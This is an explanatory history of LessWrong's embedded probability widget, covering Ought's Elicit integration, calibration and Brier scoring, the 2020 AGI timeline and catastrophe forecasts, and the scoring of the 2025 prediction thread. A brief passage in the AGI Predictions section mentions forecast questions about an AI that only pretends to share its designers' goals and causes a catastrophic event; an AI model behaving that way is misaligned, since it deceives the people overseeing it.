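# Embedded prediction questions on LessWrong and the practice of putting numbers on claims

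## How embedded predictions worked, and what became of the first version

An embedded prediction is a yes-or-no question inside a post or comment on LessWrong. Readers answer it by clicking a probability from 1% to 99%. LessWrong is a forum, running since 2009, whose members write mainly about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. It introduced the feature in November 2020 with Ought, a small nonprofit research organisation whose mission was to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning" (Ought, 2020). Ought's forecasting tool, Elicit, stored the questions and answers, and LessWrong displayed them. Elicit is now the name of an AI research assistant, but in 2020 it was a site where people recorded probabilities.

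### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

The number a reader clicks is a credence, the probability that person assigns to the claim. A single credence is nearly impossible to mark right or wrong, because a claim given 70% should still turn out false three times in ten. An observer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives claims 70%, about 70% of them turn out true. Checking this requires many settled claims. Even with 84 settled claims at 70%, a perfectly calibrated person has about a one in twenty chance of seeing the share of true ones differ from 70% by ten percentage points or more through luck.

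The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts, written as fractions, and outcomes, counted as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a reader gives 80% to each of five claims and four come true, each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the false one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. A reader who gave all five claims 95% would score about 0.18, which is worse because the larger penalty for the one miss outweighs the smaller penalties for the four hits. Clicking 50% every time yields 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasting platforms use the score to rank people. RAND, a research organisation that has since closed its platform, ranked its forecasters by a relative version of it.

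All of this requires someone to decide whether each question came out yes, no or void, which is called resolution. A vague claim must first be operationalized, or reworded so that observers can agree whether it came true.

### Asking and answering a question in 2020

*Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*, Ought's launch announcement, described how to add a question to a LessWrong post or comment. A writer typed the question into a field on the Elicit website's page for yes-or-no questions, clicked on its title, pressed a copy button, and pasted the address into the post or comment. LessWrong's editor then replaced the address with a widget, a bar running from 1% to 99%. This worked only in the site's visual editor. Anyone writing in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text, got an ordinary link.

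Readers did not need an Elicit account. Hovering over the bar showed other people's predictions and usernames. Where many people had picked similar numbers, the list showed only a few names, and the rest were visible only on Elicit. Readers could add a prediction with one click, delete it by clicking the same line again, and change their answers at any time. A commenter asked for a way to lock answers in, but Ought had no plans to build one soon.

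Elicit kept every prediction, including those people had since replaced or withdrawn, while LessWrong displayed only current ones. This confused people, including a commenter who found four predictions on the same question from one Ought employee and wondered whether all four counted towards the average. The employee explained that Ought had designed the history for questions that stay open for years, where a record of how a forecaster's view changed is useful. Several other commenters disliked seeing everyone's numbers before choosing their own because they worried about anchoring, or being pulled towards a number they had already seen. A LessWrong developer quickly wrote a setting to hide the predictions.

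To link a LessWrong account to an Elicit account, a reader emailed Ought to identify both accounts, and a staff member ran a script. The reader could then browse all their LessWrong predictions in one place, attach notes to them, answer LessWrong questions in Elicit, and see their calibration on resolved questions.

Resolution was the weakest part of the design. A question's author could settle it by clicking Yes or No on Elicit, but LessWrong did not show the result, so a reader who never linked accounts could make dozens of predictions without learning from LessWrong how they turned out. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team and posts as habryka, expected to add results to LessWrong if people liked the feature.

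Ought gave five purposes for the feature. Predicting while reading would make people stop and ask how far they agreed with the author. Writers would have to distil their claims into something a reader could bet on, and could show how sure they were. Readers would build up a personal database of predictions as they browsed. Writers would also get more granular feedback than votes or comments provide, since a reader could doubt one sentence of a post and accept the rest. Only the personal database depends much on questions resolving. Any other benefits would have come while someone was reading or writing, so they are hard to measure afterwards.

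Ought was happy for authors to use the bar for credences on any sort of claim, not just predictions about the future. One commenter proposed using it to gauge approval, from 0% for hatred to 100% for love, and was invited to experiment.

### What Ought wanted from the clicks

Ought planned to do more than build a polling widget. Its essay *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), from the month before the launch, discussed forecasts that rely on human judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. Many decisions implicitly depend on such forecasts. For example, deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising depends on forecasts of revenue with and without the advertisements.

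Ought planned for people to do nearly all the thinking in Elicit at first, breaking a question into parts and putting probabilities on each. The software would learn by imitating those steps. It would start by suggesting factors or spotting inconsistent beliefs, then turn fuzzy questions into measurable ones, and eventually propose whole breakdowns of a problem for a person to check. Ought also saw this as a test bed for safely delegating thinking to machines, because long-range questions give a learning system no quick signal of success. *2020 forecasting in review*, a survey of the field, described the agenda as oddly plausible and very ambitious, with a long way to go.

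Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, had read Ought's essay and could not see how LessWrong fitted into it. He commented under the announcement that Ought wanted the structure of people's arguments, but "it's just getting point probabilities for questions." A point probability is a single number, such as 65%, without the reasoning behind it.

Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, gave several reasons for the widget. A large stock of predictions would be useful because other people could reuse them to answer new questions. Ought might also learn from watching LessWrong's readers how to make predicting easier elsewhere. If authors used the widget to break up arguments, Ought could link each prediction to the text around it, and a model might one day generate a forecast from a paragraph. She added that it was mostly a quick experiment that both teams were excited about.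 Demski accepted much of this but called the part about context more speculative. Demski also suggested that LessWrong might later embed whole argument maps, with readers voting separately on the premises, the conclusion and the link between them.

The format of the data supports his objection. Each prediction record had fields for the number, the time, the user, a note and a source address. Readers could write notes only through Elicit, so when someone clicked 65% on LessWrong, Ought could see who had chosen that number and when, but not why. The source address led back to the surrounding paragraph, but that contained the author's reasoning rather than the voter's.

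### Earlier polls on LessWrong and Arbital

LessWrong users had wanted probability polls for a decade before embedded predictions arrived. In 2010 a programmer posting as jimrandomh began writing polling code for the site, including polls that asked for a probability. He got it mostly working, but lost motivation for lack of feedback and left the code in a public repository. Readers could not use the polls until 2012, when another volunteer, John Simon, finished the code and the site's administrators enabled it. *Less Wrong Polls in Comments* announced the feature.

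Readers of those polls had to submit a ballot before they could see the results, and they voted anonymously unless they unticked a box. The 2020 widget put names on votes and showed them to everyone from the start. The older system also calculated a mean and a median for numerical polls. Within days of its launch, pranksters wrecked the mean of one open-ended poll by entering guesses of around minus three quintillion. The 2020 widget prevents this because its bar only runs from 1% to 99%.

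A closer ancestor was Arbital, a website that LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and a programmer colleague started in 2015. They intended it as a better Wikipedia, mainly for explaining mathematics and AI safety. Too few people wrote explanations, so the team turned to online debate instead. *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer's history of the project, describes a new design built around the "claim", a page holding one proposition on which users voted with a probability or a degree of agreement. Authors could reuse a claim in later posts, so that votes from many discussions would collect in one place. The team listed the use of probabilities first among the habits it hoped to encourage.

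Vague wording caused trouble on Arbital, as it later did on LessWrong. One user asked whether a claim about "many" projects meant 5, 50 or 500. Without knowing, he could not learn much from other people's votes.

The project stopped in 2017. Its programmer had concluded that although almost everyone wanted better online discussion, almost nobody, including him, was willing to work for it. The LessWrong team moved Arbital's public pages to their own site in February 2025. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, their post about the move, described Arbital's claims and LessWrong's predictions as "close to identical features".

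### Who used it

The announcement cited two early examples. Zvi Mowshowitz had used the widget for predictions in his weekly posts on COVID. Daniel Kokotajlo's post on soft takeoff, the scenario in which AI advances gradually, had bars for credences on its claims. By 21 November, LessWrong also had a post collecting questions about AGI. In early December, the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site that shares LessWrong's software, enabled the same embeds, according to *Forum update new features December 2020* (2020).

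Some of the liveliest use was on the announcement. A commenter predicted that having to go to Elicit's website would put people off, because an author had to remember that the feature existed, find the right page, and still be motivated enough to do it. The commenter thought a button in LessWrong's editor would help a good deal. People then put probabilities on whether the button would exist by 1 July 2021. Habryka, who had a say in whether it was built, gave 60%. A user called jacobjacob gave a lower probability, arguing that people are bad at predicting how much they will get done and that enthusiasm a few days after a launch is weak evidence.

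The numbers made a disagreement visible, and people gave some of their reasons. But much of the thread was about whether jacobjacob's high rank on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, meant others should defer to him, and whether that rank measured accuracy or just activity. The button eventually arrived, after the deadline.

Neither Ought nor LessWrong appears to have published a count of questions or votes, so the scale of use has to be inferred. A list under the announcement shows 21 later posts and comments that link to it. Twelve date from the seven weeks between 21 November 2020 and 9 January 2021, and only two from the rest of 2021. This is consistent with a burst of interest that soon faded, but the links are a crude measure of use, since authors who knew the widget had no need to link to its announcement, and some of the links are about other things.

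In March 2021, *Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, 2021) presented a search tool that covered most public forecasting platforms, including all active questions on Elicit. The tool held about 2,100 active questions, of which about 1,200 were on Metaculus. Elicit, whose questions included LessWrong's, therefore had at most about 900, and probably far fewer, because the rest also included questions from around ten other platforms. Sempere gave Elicit's questions one star out of five for robustness, the lowest mark, however many people had answered them.

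### The end of the Elicit version

Ought was already turning its attention to a research assistant. On 16 December 2020, less than a month after the launch, jungofthewon (2020) sought testers for a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*. By August 2022, Ought had ten people and was introducing Elicit as an AI research assistant. Elicit's *Privacy Policy* (2023) shows that a separate company, Elicit Research, was running the site by September 2023.

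The first recorded sign of trouble with the widget came on 15 December 2021, when a LessWrong member reviewing the announcement found that Elicit's page for yes-or-no questions was down. The reviewer admired both teams for building something where others only wrote posts, and compared the effort to warming ice from 10 to 31 degrees Fahrenheit, which leaves it solid but much closer to melting.

To explain why so little had changed, the reviewer said that authors needed dozens of worked examples to recognise when a question was worth embedding, and could not recall any follow-up posts or revisions after the launch. The reviewer also repeated two requests from the year before, for a way to create questions inside LessWrong's editor and for a feed of recent predictions. The complaint about the editor seems the strongest, because authors had to leave the page to create a question and then come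 back, while readers could still find questions in posts without a feed.

The outage may have been temporary. The EA Forum's user manual of April 2022 and a list of embeddable content from that October both link to the announcement, which suggests that the service was running again. LessWrong's widget fetched its questions from Ought through a programming interface, so it could work only as long as Ought kept that interface open. Ought eventually closed it, though neither organisation seems to have published the date. LessWrong copied the existing questions and predictions into its own database and made them read-only, so readers could still see who had predicted what but could no longer vote. They stayed that way until the feature returned, without Elicit, on 30 December 2024 in habryka (2024), *2025 Prediction Thread*.

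## The 2020 forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

In August 2020, three months before the widget existed, LessWrong users were posting forecasts made in Elicit. They drew curves showing how likely they thought human-level AI was to arrive at each point in the century, which gave far more information than a click on the widget.

*Forecasting Thread* grew out of a blog post by Alex Irpan, an AI researcher who had just revised his forecast. A reader noticed that Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 15 years and then a 40% chance in the ten years after that, which implied an oddly firm view of when progress would speed up. An Elicit developer plotted the numbers, which made the jump much easier to see. Others wanted to plot their own forecasts, so Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace (2020) started the thread and required every answer to be a forecast.

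### Drawing a timeline in bins

Elicit built each curve from bins, which were spans of dates with a probability assigned to each. For example, someone who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 left the start date blank, typed 2050 as the end date and entered 50%. The graph ran from January 2021 to January 2100, and a separate box held the probability of AGI arriving after 2100 or never. Users saved a snapshot of their curve and pasted the link into a comment, and others could then load that curve onto the same graph as their own.

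Most people explained each bin of their forecast with a scenario. Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, put 25% on AGI coming from existing techniques, probably between 2024 and 2037. He reached 25% by multiplying the chances of three steps: 3/4 for a language model with human-level ability, 2/3 for adding vision, and 1/2 for adding the ability to act in the world. He spread the other 75% evenly over the century and beyond because he thought nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

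A user called datscilly started instead from the rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has. If a search has gone on for n years, the rule gives it an n/(n + t) chance of lasting at least t more. AI research began in 1956, so n was 64, and the rule gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. The forecast datscilly posted blended this with a much earlier range, 2028 to 2045, for the case in which the machine learning methods of the day were enough to reach AGI. Another commenter objected to counting in years because most AI researchers had worked only in the previous decade or so. Applying the same rule to researcher-years would bring AGI much closer.

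Fourteen people posted forecasts. Ngo, who wrote the retrospective *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, combined them into a single curve, weighting each by the votes on its comment. The median of the combined curve was 20 June 2047, and the most likely date was 2 November 2033. The dates are far apart because several people's forecasts had a sharp peak in the next 15 years, in case existing methods were enough, followed by a long, low stretch in case they were not. Individual medians ran from June 2030 to after 2100.

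The exact days in Ngo's combined figures are not meaningful. Weighting by votes is also questionable, because LessWrong users vote for comments they find interesting or well argued, not necessarily for the forecaster most likely to be right. Ngo offered the figures mostly for curiosity's sake.

### Who changed their mind

Ngo hoped that public forecasts would help people find their disagreements and settle them, and one of her measures of success was how many people changed their minds. She counted two in the thread, Pace and Perez, and several more outside it.

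Pace had first put 30% on humanity reaching a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone, which would leave as much time as needed to make it safe. A commenter called that wildly optimistic. Pace agreed and posted a new curve, with 20% on AGI within 15 years, 55% on 2035 to 2070, 10% on 2070 to 2100, and 15% on everything later. That last category now included the collapse of civilisation as well as the stable state. Perez raised his probability of no AGI by 2100 from 5% to 15% after feedback from the researcher Adam Gleave.

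In both cases someone had questioned a particular number, which is what Ngo hoped the format would make easy. But these were only two cases out of fourteen, and part of Pace's revision corrected an entry error. He had put some of his probability under 2080–2100 when he meant after 2100. One reader had mistaken the resulting hump for a prediction of a long AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, followed by a breakthrough in the 2080s.

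Perez revised his forecast again in the comments on the retrospective. Ought blended his curve with datscilly's, which moved his median from 2046 to 2040. He said the blend represented his beliefs better, but worried that it might count some routes to AGI twice, since datscilly's forecast already allowed for the possibility that existing methods would be enough.

The curves also let people work out betting odds when they disagreed. Kokotajlo's gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030, and a user called SDM's gave 5%. A commenter proposed a bet at the midpoint, 22%, in which SDM would pay $78 if AGI came before 2030 and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. By their own probabilities, each expected to gain $17. SDM was willing. The problem for Kokotajlo was that if he won, he would either be dead or have little need for money, so for him the bet was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance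 of getting nothing useful.

### A question without a fixed definition

Forecasters in the thread gave a "timeline until human-level AGI", and each decided what that meant. Ngo thought this "worked surprisingly well" because it brought out disagreements about the meaning of AGI that a strict definition would have hidden. One person forecast radical economic or scientific progress. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said he did not know what people meant by AGI and forecast "transformative AI" instead.

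A commenter on the retrospective replied that the numbers were not meaningful because AGI could mean different things. It could mean a collection of services able to replace most menial jobs with better than even success, or a single system that does everything any human can do, at least as well, with no special training and at no extra cost. The commenter said years or decades might separate the two.

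Tim Dettmers, who works on the hardware and efficiency of large language models, gave the best evidence for this objection. He required that AGI make no "silly" mistakes, and concluded that ordinary computers could never reach it because chips would soon hit physical limits. He gave his distribution a peak at 2035–2037, in case quantum computers worked, and put the rest of the probability after 2100. He added that he would roughly agree with Perez if AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, which would move his forecast from "probably never" to close to the middle of the group.

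The objection is right about the median, because averaging forecasts of different events does not produce a forecast of any of them. Ngo partly conceded this when she declined to make a specific claim about AGI from the combined figures. Her point holds for the individual comments, where people explained what they were forecasting. A loose question is a reasonable way to find out how people understand a term if they also write down their definitions, which people who only click on a bar do not do.

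### The 2047 median beside forecasts from 2026

These forecasts are now a historical record of what fourteen people thought a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. One 2026 result looks very similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median year for AGI of 2047 and AI experts gave 2050. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

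The matching years are not directly comparable, because the panel gave its year on the assumption that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this 80% likely. The 2020 median had no such condition, and about a fifth of the combined curve lay after 2100. Removing that fifth moves the 2020 median to the date by which the full curve reached 40%, which falls between 2036, when the curve had reached about 30%, and 2047. On this basis, the LessWrong group expected AGI sooner than the 2026 superforecasters did, as far as such different definitions allow a comparison.

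The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less.

Kokotajlo, who had one of the earliest forecasts in 2020, now belongs to a group that expects AGI much sooner. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The combined 2020 curve gave only about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036. The group's previous forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), defines such AI as at least matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It assumes that development goes as fast as is technically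 feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count against the forecast.

The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the estimate is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines usually doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because the data needed in other fields may be slow to collect.

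### The "AGI Predictions" post

*AGI Predictions*, published on 21 November 2020, was the widget's first large trial on AI questions. It gathered questions on which LessWrong's members seemed to disagree, and any member could answer them. This time the post defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

Three questions were about what building AGI would take: deep learning with small variations, one to three more insights as important as deep learning, or more than three. Only one of these could be true, so the post asked readers to keep the total of their three probabilities at or below 100%. Other questions were about whether making AI systems larger would stop improving them before AGI, and whether people would speak of another AI winter.

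The safety questions had more detailed definitions. An arms race meant that, two years before superintelligent AGI, at least two competing projects would be within two years of each other's technology. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. One question was whether AGI would cause such a catastrophe if everyone working on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, continued their work. Another was whether it would do so if the existing alignment research community stopped all work aimed directly at safety on 20 November 2020.

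Early answers on catastrophe varied widely. The highest at that point were 85%, 80% and 76%, and the commenter at 85% asked why everyone else was so optimistic. A commenter at 58% pointed to the safety teams at large AI projects, which they thought were doing very good work. Another at 40% listed many ways disaster might be avoided, from a global totalitarian regime to being wrong about the risk, but added that 40% was still a very high chance of everybody dying.

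Another reply gives some reason to doubt all these numbers. Its writer was often tempted to downplay how likely catastrophe seemed, for fear that people would drive themselves crazy around alignment researchers. Votes were shown with usernames, so each one was a public statement as well as a report of belief.

### What 53% and 93% imply

Kokotajlo gave catastrophe a 53% chance if the alignment community kept working and 93% if it stopped. A commenter worked out what this pair of answers implied. Let a be the chance that the community averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Catastrophe then occurs only if it was coming anyway and the community fails to stop it:

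0.93 × (1 − a) = 0.53, so a = 1 − 0.53/0.93 ≈ 0.43.

This assumes that the community never causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If it might cause one, *a* would have to be higher than 43% to produce the same two answers.

The commenter found the result almost unjustifiable. Kokotajlo gave one small group of researchers a 43% chance of solving a problem that everyone else would fail to solve. He left only 7% for every other way of avoiding disaster, including that the companies building AI would solve the problem themselves or that the worry was largely mistaken. AI developers have to put some effort into making their systems do what people want, because systems that don't are of little use.

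The commenter also thought the two chances should rise and fall together. Supporters of the community cited its work on iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on hard problems by having people and AI assistants break them into easier ones. If alignment is easy enough for that idea to be a huge step forward, other developers would have a fair chance of finding something similar while trying to get their own systems to work.

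Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and intuitively and could easily have made a silly mistake. After reflection he kept the 7%. He expected that without the community, fewer and less capable people would work on the problem, and only half-heartedly. He was less sure of the 53% and said he might be too optimistic about what would happen if the community continued. But he thought the community had made steady progress, and that OpenAI and DeepMind took safety mildly seriously because some of its members worked there.

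The criticism is strongest against the size of the gap. Kokotajlo's reply explains why the community might be better than its replacements, but not why the problem would be tractable for one group and nearly hopeless for all others. An essay could have said that alignment researchers made a great difference without anyone noticing how much the argument depended on that claim. Because the two numbers appeared on adjacent bars, any reader could divide one by the other and see how large the claimed difference was.

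The person who answered 40% had first given 70% for a world without the community's work, which also implies a 43% chance of rescue. They cut the 70% to 60% after noticing that only the *current* community would stop, which lowers the implied chance to 33%. Another commenter also lowered their answer, having first read the question as describing a world where nobody cared about safety at all. Some of the gap between the two questions therefore came from misreading.

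### Testing whether answers fit together

The post also included a question about economic growth, as a way to measure how suddenly AI would transform the world. The question came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth counted as gradual if it did, and as sudden if a one-year doubling came with no four-year doubling before it. Readers gave a probability for gradual growth, then a probability of catastrophe if growth was gradual and another if it was sudden.

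A commenter pointed out that these three answers determine the overall probability of catastrophe, through the law of total probability. With the vertical bar read as "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | gradual) × P(gradual) + P(catastrophe | not gradual) × P(not gradual)

The commenter's intuitive estimate of the chance of catastrophe given sudden growth was about 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%, so they decided to enter the calculated figure. Someone replied that this favoured the first three answers only because they came first, and that it would be better to adjust all four until they were consistent and felt as plausible as possible.

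The test itself has a flaw. Suppose a reader gives 54% to catastrophe overall, 40% to gradual growth, 30% to catastrophe under gradual growth and 50% to catastrophe under sudden growth. The formula yields 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.42, 12 points below the stated 54%.

The reader may still be perfectly consistent, because growth that is not gradual need not be sudden. World output might never double that fast. Or, as one commenter thought quite likely, AI might kill everyone before output had risen much. Suppose the reader gives sudden growth 20% and neither pattern 40%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if neither occurs. The full sum is then

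0.30 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.54,

exactly the stated answer.

The post had no question about how likely or how dangerous the third case was, so the complete test can't be run from the clicks alone, but a weaker check is possible. Catastrophe under gradual growth contributes 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 points to this reader's total, and the remaining 60% of possibilities can add anything from 0 to 60 points, so any overall answer from 12% to 72% would be consistent. This check can detect a gross contradiction, but not the 12-point gap that the simpler formula seemed to show.

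### Faulty wording, found after the votes

The growth questions had a more basic fault. They asked when world GDP *growth* would double, but the author meant world GDP. A commenter noted that growth doubles whenever it goes from 0.5% a year to 1%, which has little to do with a transformed economy. People had already voted by then. The author added corrected questions and left the old ones in place for reference. Readers can't tell from a forecast on the original questions whether the forecaster followed the literal wording or guessed what the author meant.

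Other questions were worded correctly but still unclear. The post called the questions about further breakthroughs "self-explanatory", yet a commenter asked what counted as an insight on the level of deep learning. They suggested that a successor to backpropagation (the standard method for training neural networks) would count, a fix for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) would not, and automated network design was a grey area. Two readers who agreed about the future of AI research could have given opposite answers because they disagreed about which insights counted.

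A stricter definition could mislead people too. One question was whether more than half of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030, and a commenter thought most already did, in their own terms. But to count as agreeing under the post's definition, researchers had to believe that some concern was still unsolved and that nobody should build superintelligent AI until it was solved. Another reader thought this strictness explained the low estimates.

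In the comments, someone added two questions about AI that only pretends to share its designers' goals. The first was whether such an AI would cause a "catastrophic" event before AGI. The second was whether that event would raise alignment's share of AI research spending by more than half within two years. The asker used "catastrophic" to mean an event that endangered several people, but one voter had taken it to mean hundreds of thousands of deaths. After learning the intended meaning, the voter said their answer about spending was far too high, because a near miss in a hospital might change very little. The asker agreed that "nearly-deadly accident" might have been a better phrase.

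## The feature's return and the 2025 Prediction Thread

On 30 December 2024, LessWrong released a version of the widget that needs no outside service. LessWrong stores the questions and votes itself, although Elicit's name remains in parts of the code. To turn a sentence into a question, an author highlights it in the editor and clicks a crystal-ball icon on the toolbar. Any logged-in reader can then put a probability on it.

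Voting still takes one click, which caused trouble on phones. Readers were used to tapping the site's reactions to reveal hidden information, but tapping a prediction cast a vote. One reader tried to undo an accidental vote with a second click, which the design allowed, but got an error because the database rejected an empty prediction. The user jimrandomh, who had started LessWrong's first polling code in 2010, fixed the bug.

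According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team revived the feature because it resembled Arbital's claims. The feature also took over the name, and jimrandomh was already calling it "our Claims feature" in the comments on the 2025 thread.

### Why LessWrong kept no score

A reader soon asked how LessWrong would score predictions once they resolved. Habryka did not want site-wide scoring, because he did not want people to worry much about operationalization. If people kept using the feature, he expected to add a way to resolve questions, notify voters and show who had been right. He thought anything more ambitious was unlikely because Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, was already doing well.

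The other developer, jimrandomh, had no plans either, but said the team might build a leaderboard in a year. He promised that any scoring would be incentive-compatible, meaning that people would do best by entering what they really believed. The Brier score has this property. If someone believes a claim has probability p and enters q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. But this covers only one question, answered once. LessWrong's readers choose which questions to answer and when, so a leaderboard of average scores would reward people for waiting until a question was nearly settled.

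Unscored questions can still be useful because they can show where people disagree before the outcome is known. In the thread, a user called Screwtape asked whether anyone would connect the feature to Fatebook, a site for recording personal predictions, by the end of July 2025, and whether, if someone did, it would be Screwtape. Screwtape answered 75% and 40%, while Ben Pace of the LessWrong team answered 30% and 86%. Multiplying each pair gives the chance that Screwtape would build the connection, which was 30% by Screwtape's answers and 26% by Pace's. Nearly all their disagreement was about whether somebody else would build it, which had a 45% chance by Screwtape's answers and a 4% chance by Pace's.

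### Scoring the thread

Habryka's 2025 Prediction Thread opened on the day the feature launched, with questions mostly about AI. Unless otherwise specified, the questions concerned the state of the world at midnight Pacific time on 31 December 2025. Habryka warned that he had not worded everything perfectly and would resolve the questions using his best judgement. He does not appear to have published any resolutions.

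The table covers six of the AI questions, using the votes as they stood about eight months after the thread opened. The last column is the Brier score of the mean forecast.

| Event, by the end of 2025 | Forecasters | Mean forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model reaches 50% on FrontierMath | 57 | 62.8% | No | 0.394 |
| An AI model reaches 75% on FrontierMath | 52 | 46.8% | No | 0.219 |
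| OpenAI reports "Medium" risk for Model Autonomy | 28 | 52.3% | Yes | 0.227 |
| Anthropic declares having reached ASL-3 | 26 | 51.5% | Disputed | 0.235 if yes, 0.266 if no |
| OpenAI reports "High" risk for Persuasion | 30 | 28.2% | No or void | 0.079 if no |
| An AI system causes at least $100 million in damage, in a way that would have triggered SB 1047 | 42 | 14.4% | Probably no | 0.021 if no |

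If ASL-3 counts as a yes and Persuasion as a no, the average Brier score is 0.196, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Voiding the Persuasion question raises the average to 0.219. Leaving out SB 1047 as well raises it to 0.269, so the group's advantage over that baseline comes entirely from the two events it thought unlikely.

The worst forecast was about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, put the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. Of the 57 people who voted on the 50% mark, 42 thought a model was more likely than not to reach it. All 44 people who voted on both marks were at least coherent in giving the higher one the lower probability.

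The timing of the thread probably contributed to the error. Ten days before it opened, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. He later thought he had read too much into o3's jump. He had also relied on the benchmark's difficulty levels, reasoning that a model that could solve most of the graduate-level problems would score about 75%. But the levels poorly predicted which problems a model could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

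One reader, gw, gave a 5% chance that a model would reach the 75% mark, the lowest number of any voter. Surprised by the other votes, gw offered to bet two dollars to one that no model would reach it. That bet should have appealed to anyone who put the chance above one in three, as 39 of the 52 voters did. Nobody accepted in the comments, though one person later asked whether the offer was still open. The stakes were small, and gw had limited the bet to general-purpose models, whereas the question also allowed systems built for mathematics. Even so, people seem to have voted more readily than they would have bet.

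The Model Autonomy question was the easiest to resolve. At the time, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium on Model Autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering.

### Whether Anthropic reached ASL-3

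Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "ASL" to mean AI Safety Level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which was in force when Habryka wrote his question, defines an ASL standard as a set of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

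In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. But the announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, said the company had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described the step as precautionary and left open a return to ASL-2.

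The case for "no" is that people naturally take "reached ASL-3" to describe what a model can do, and Anthropic explicitly declined to say that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The distinction confused even close followers of the company, such as a commenter on the EA Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who didn't understand how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

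The case for "yes" seems stronger. In the policy, "ASL-3" refers to the set of safeguards, and Anthropic publicly declared that it had put them in place. When Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, as happened here, its policy was also to act as though the model had passed it. Someone who voted "no" because they doubted that Claude would become that dangerous in 2025 could still fairly complain.

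The choice barely affects the group's score, because its mean was so close to 50%, but it matters a great deal for individuals. The most confident voter gave 90%, which scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.

### The category OpenAI dropped

The question about persuasion had a different problem. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. OpenAI's next system card, for o3 and o4-mini, assessed three categories of risk, none of which was persuasion. OpenAI's last rating for persuasion was Medium.

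The question resolves to "no" on a literal reading, because OpenAI never reported High risk in that category. A forecaster could have allowed for the chance that OpenAI would change its policy within a year. But most voters were presumably estimating how persuasive OpenAI's models would become, and OpenAI stopped publishing ratings on that after three and a half months. Voiding the question is fairer to those voters, but it also removes one of the group's best scores.

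The same update removed the Low and Medium levels. If o3-mini had not reached Medium on Model Autonomy in January, that question might have become impossible to settle too. Company policies are a convenient source of questions because the company announces the answer, but they change often. Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

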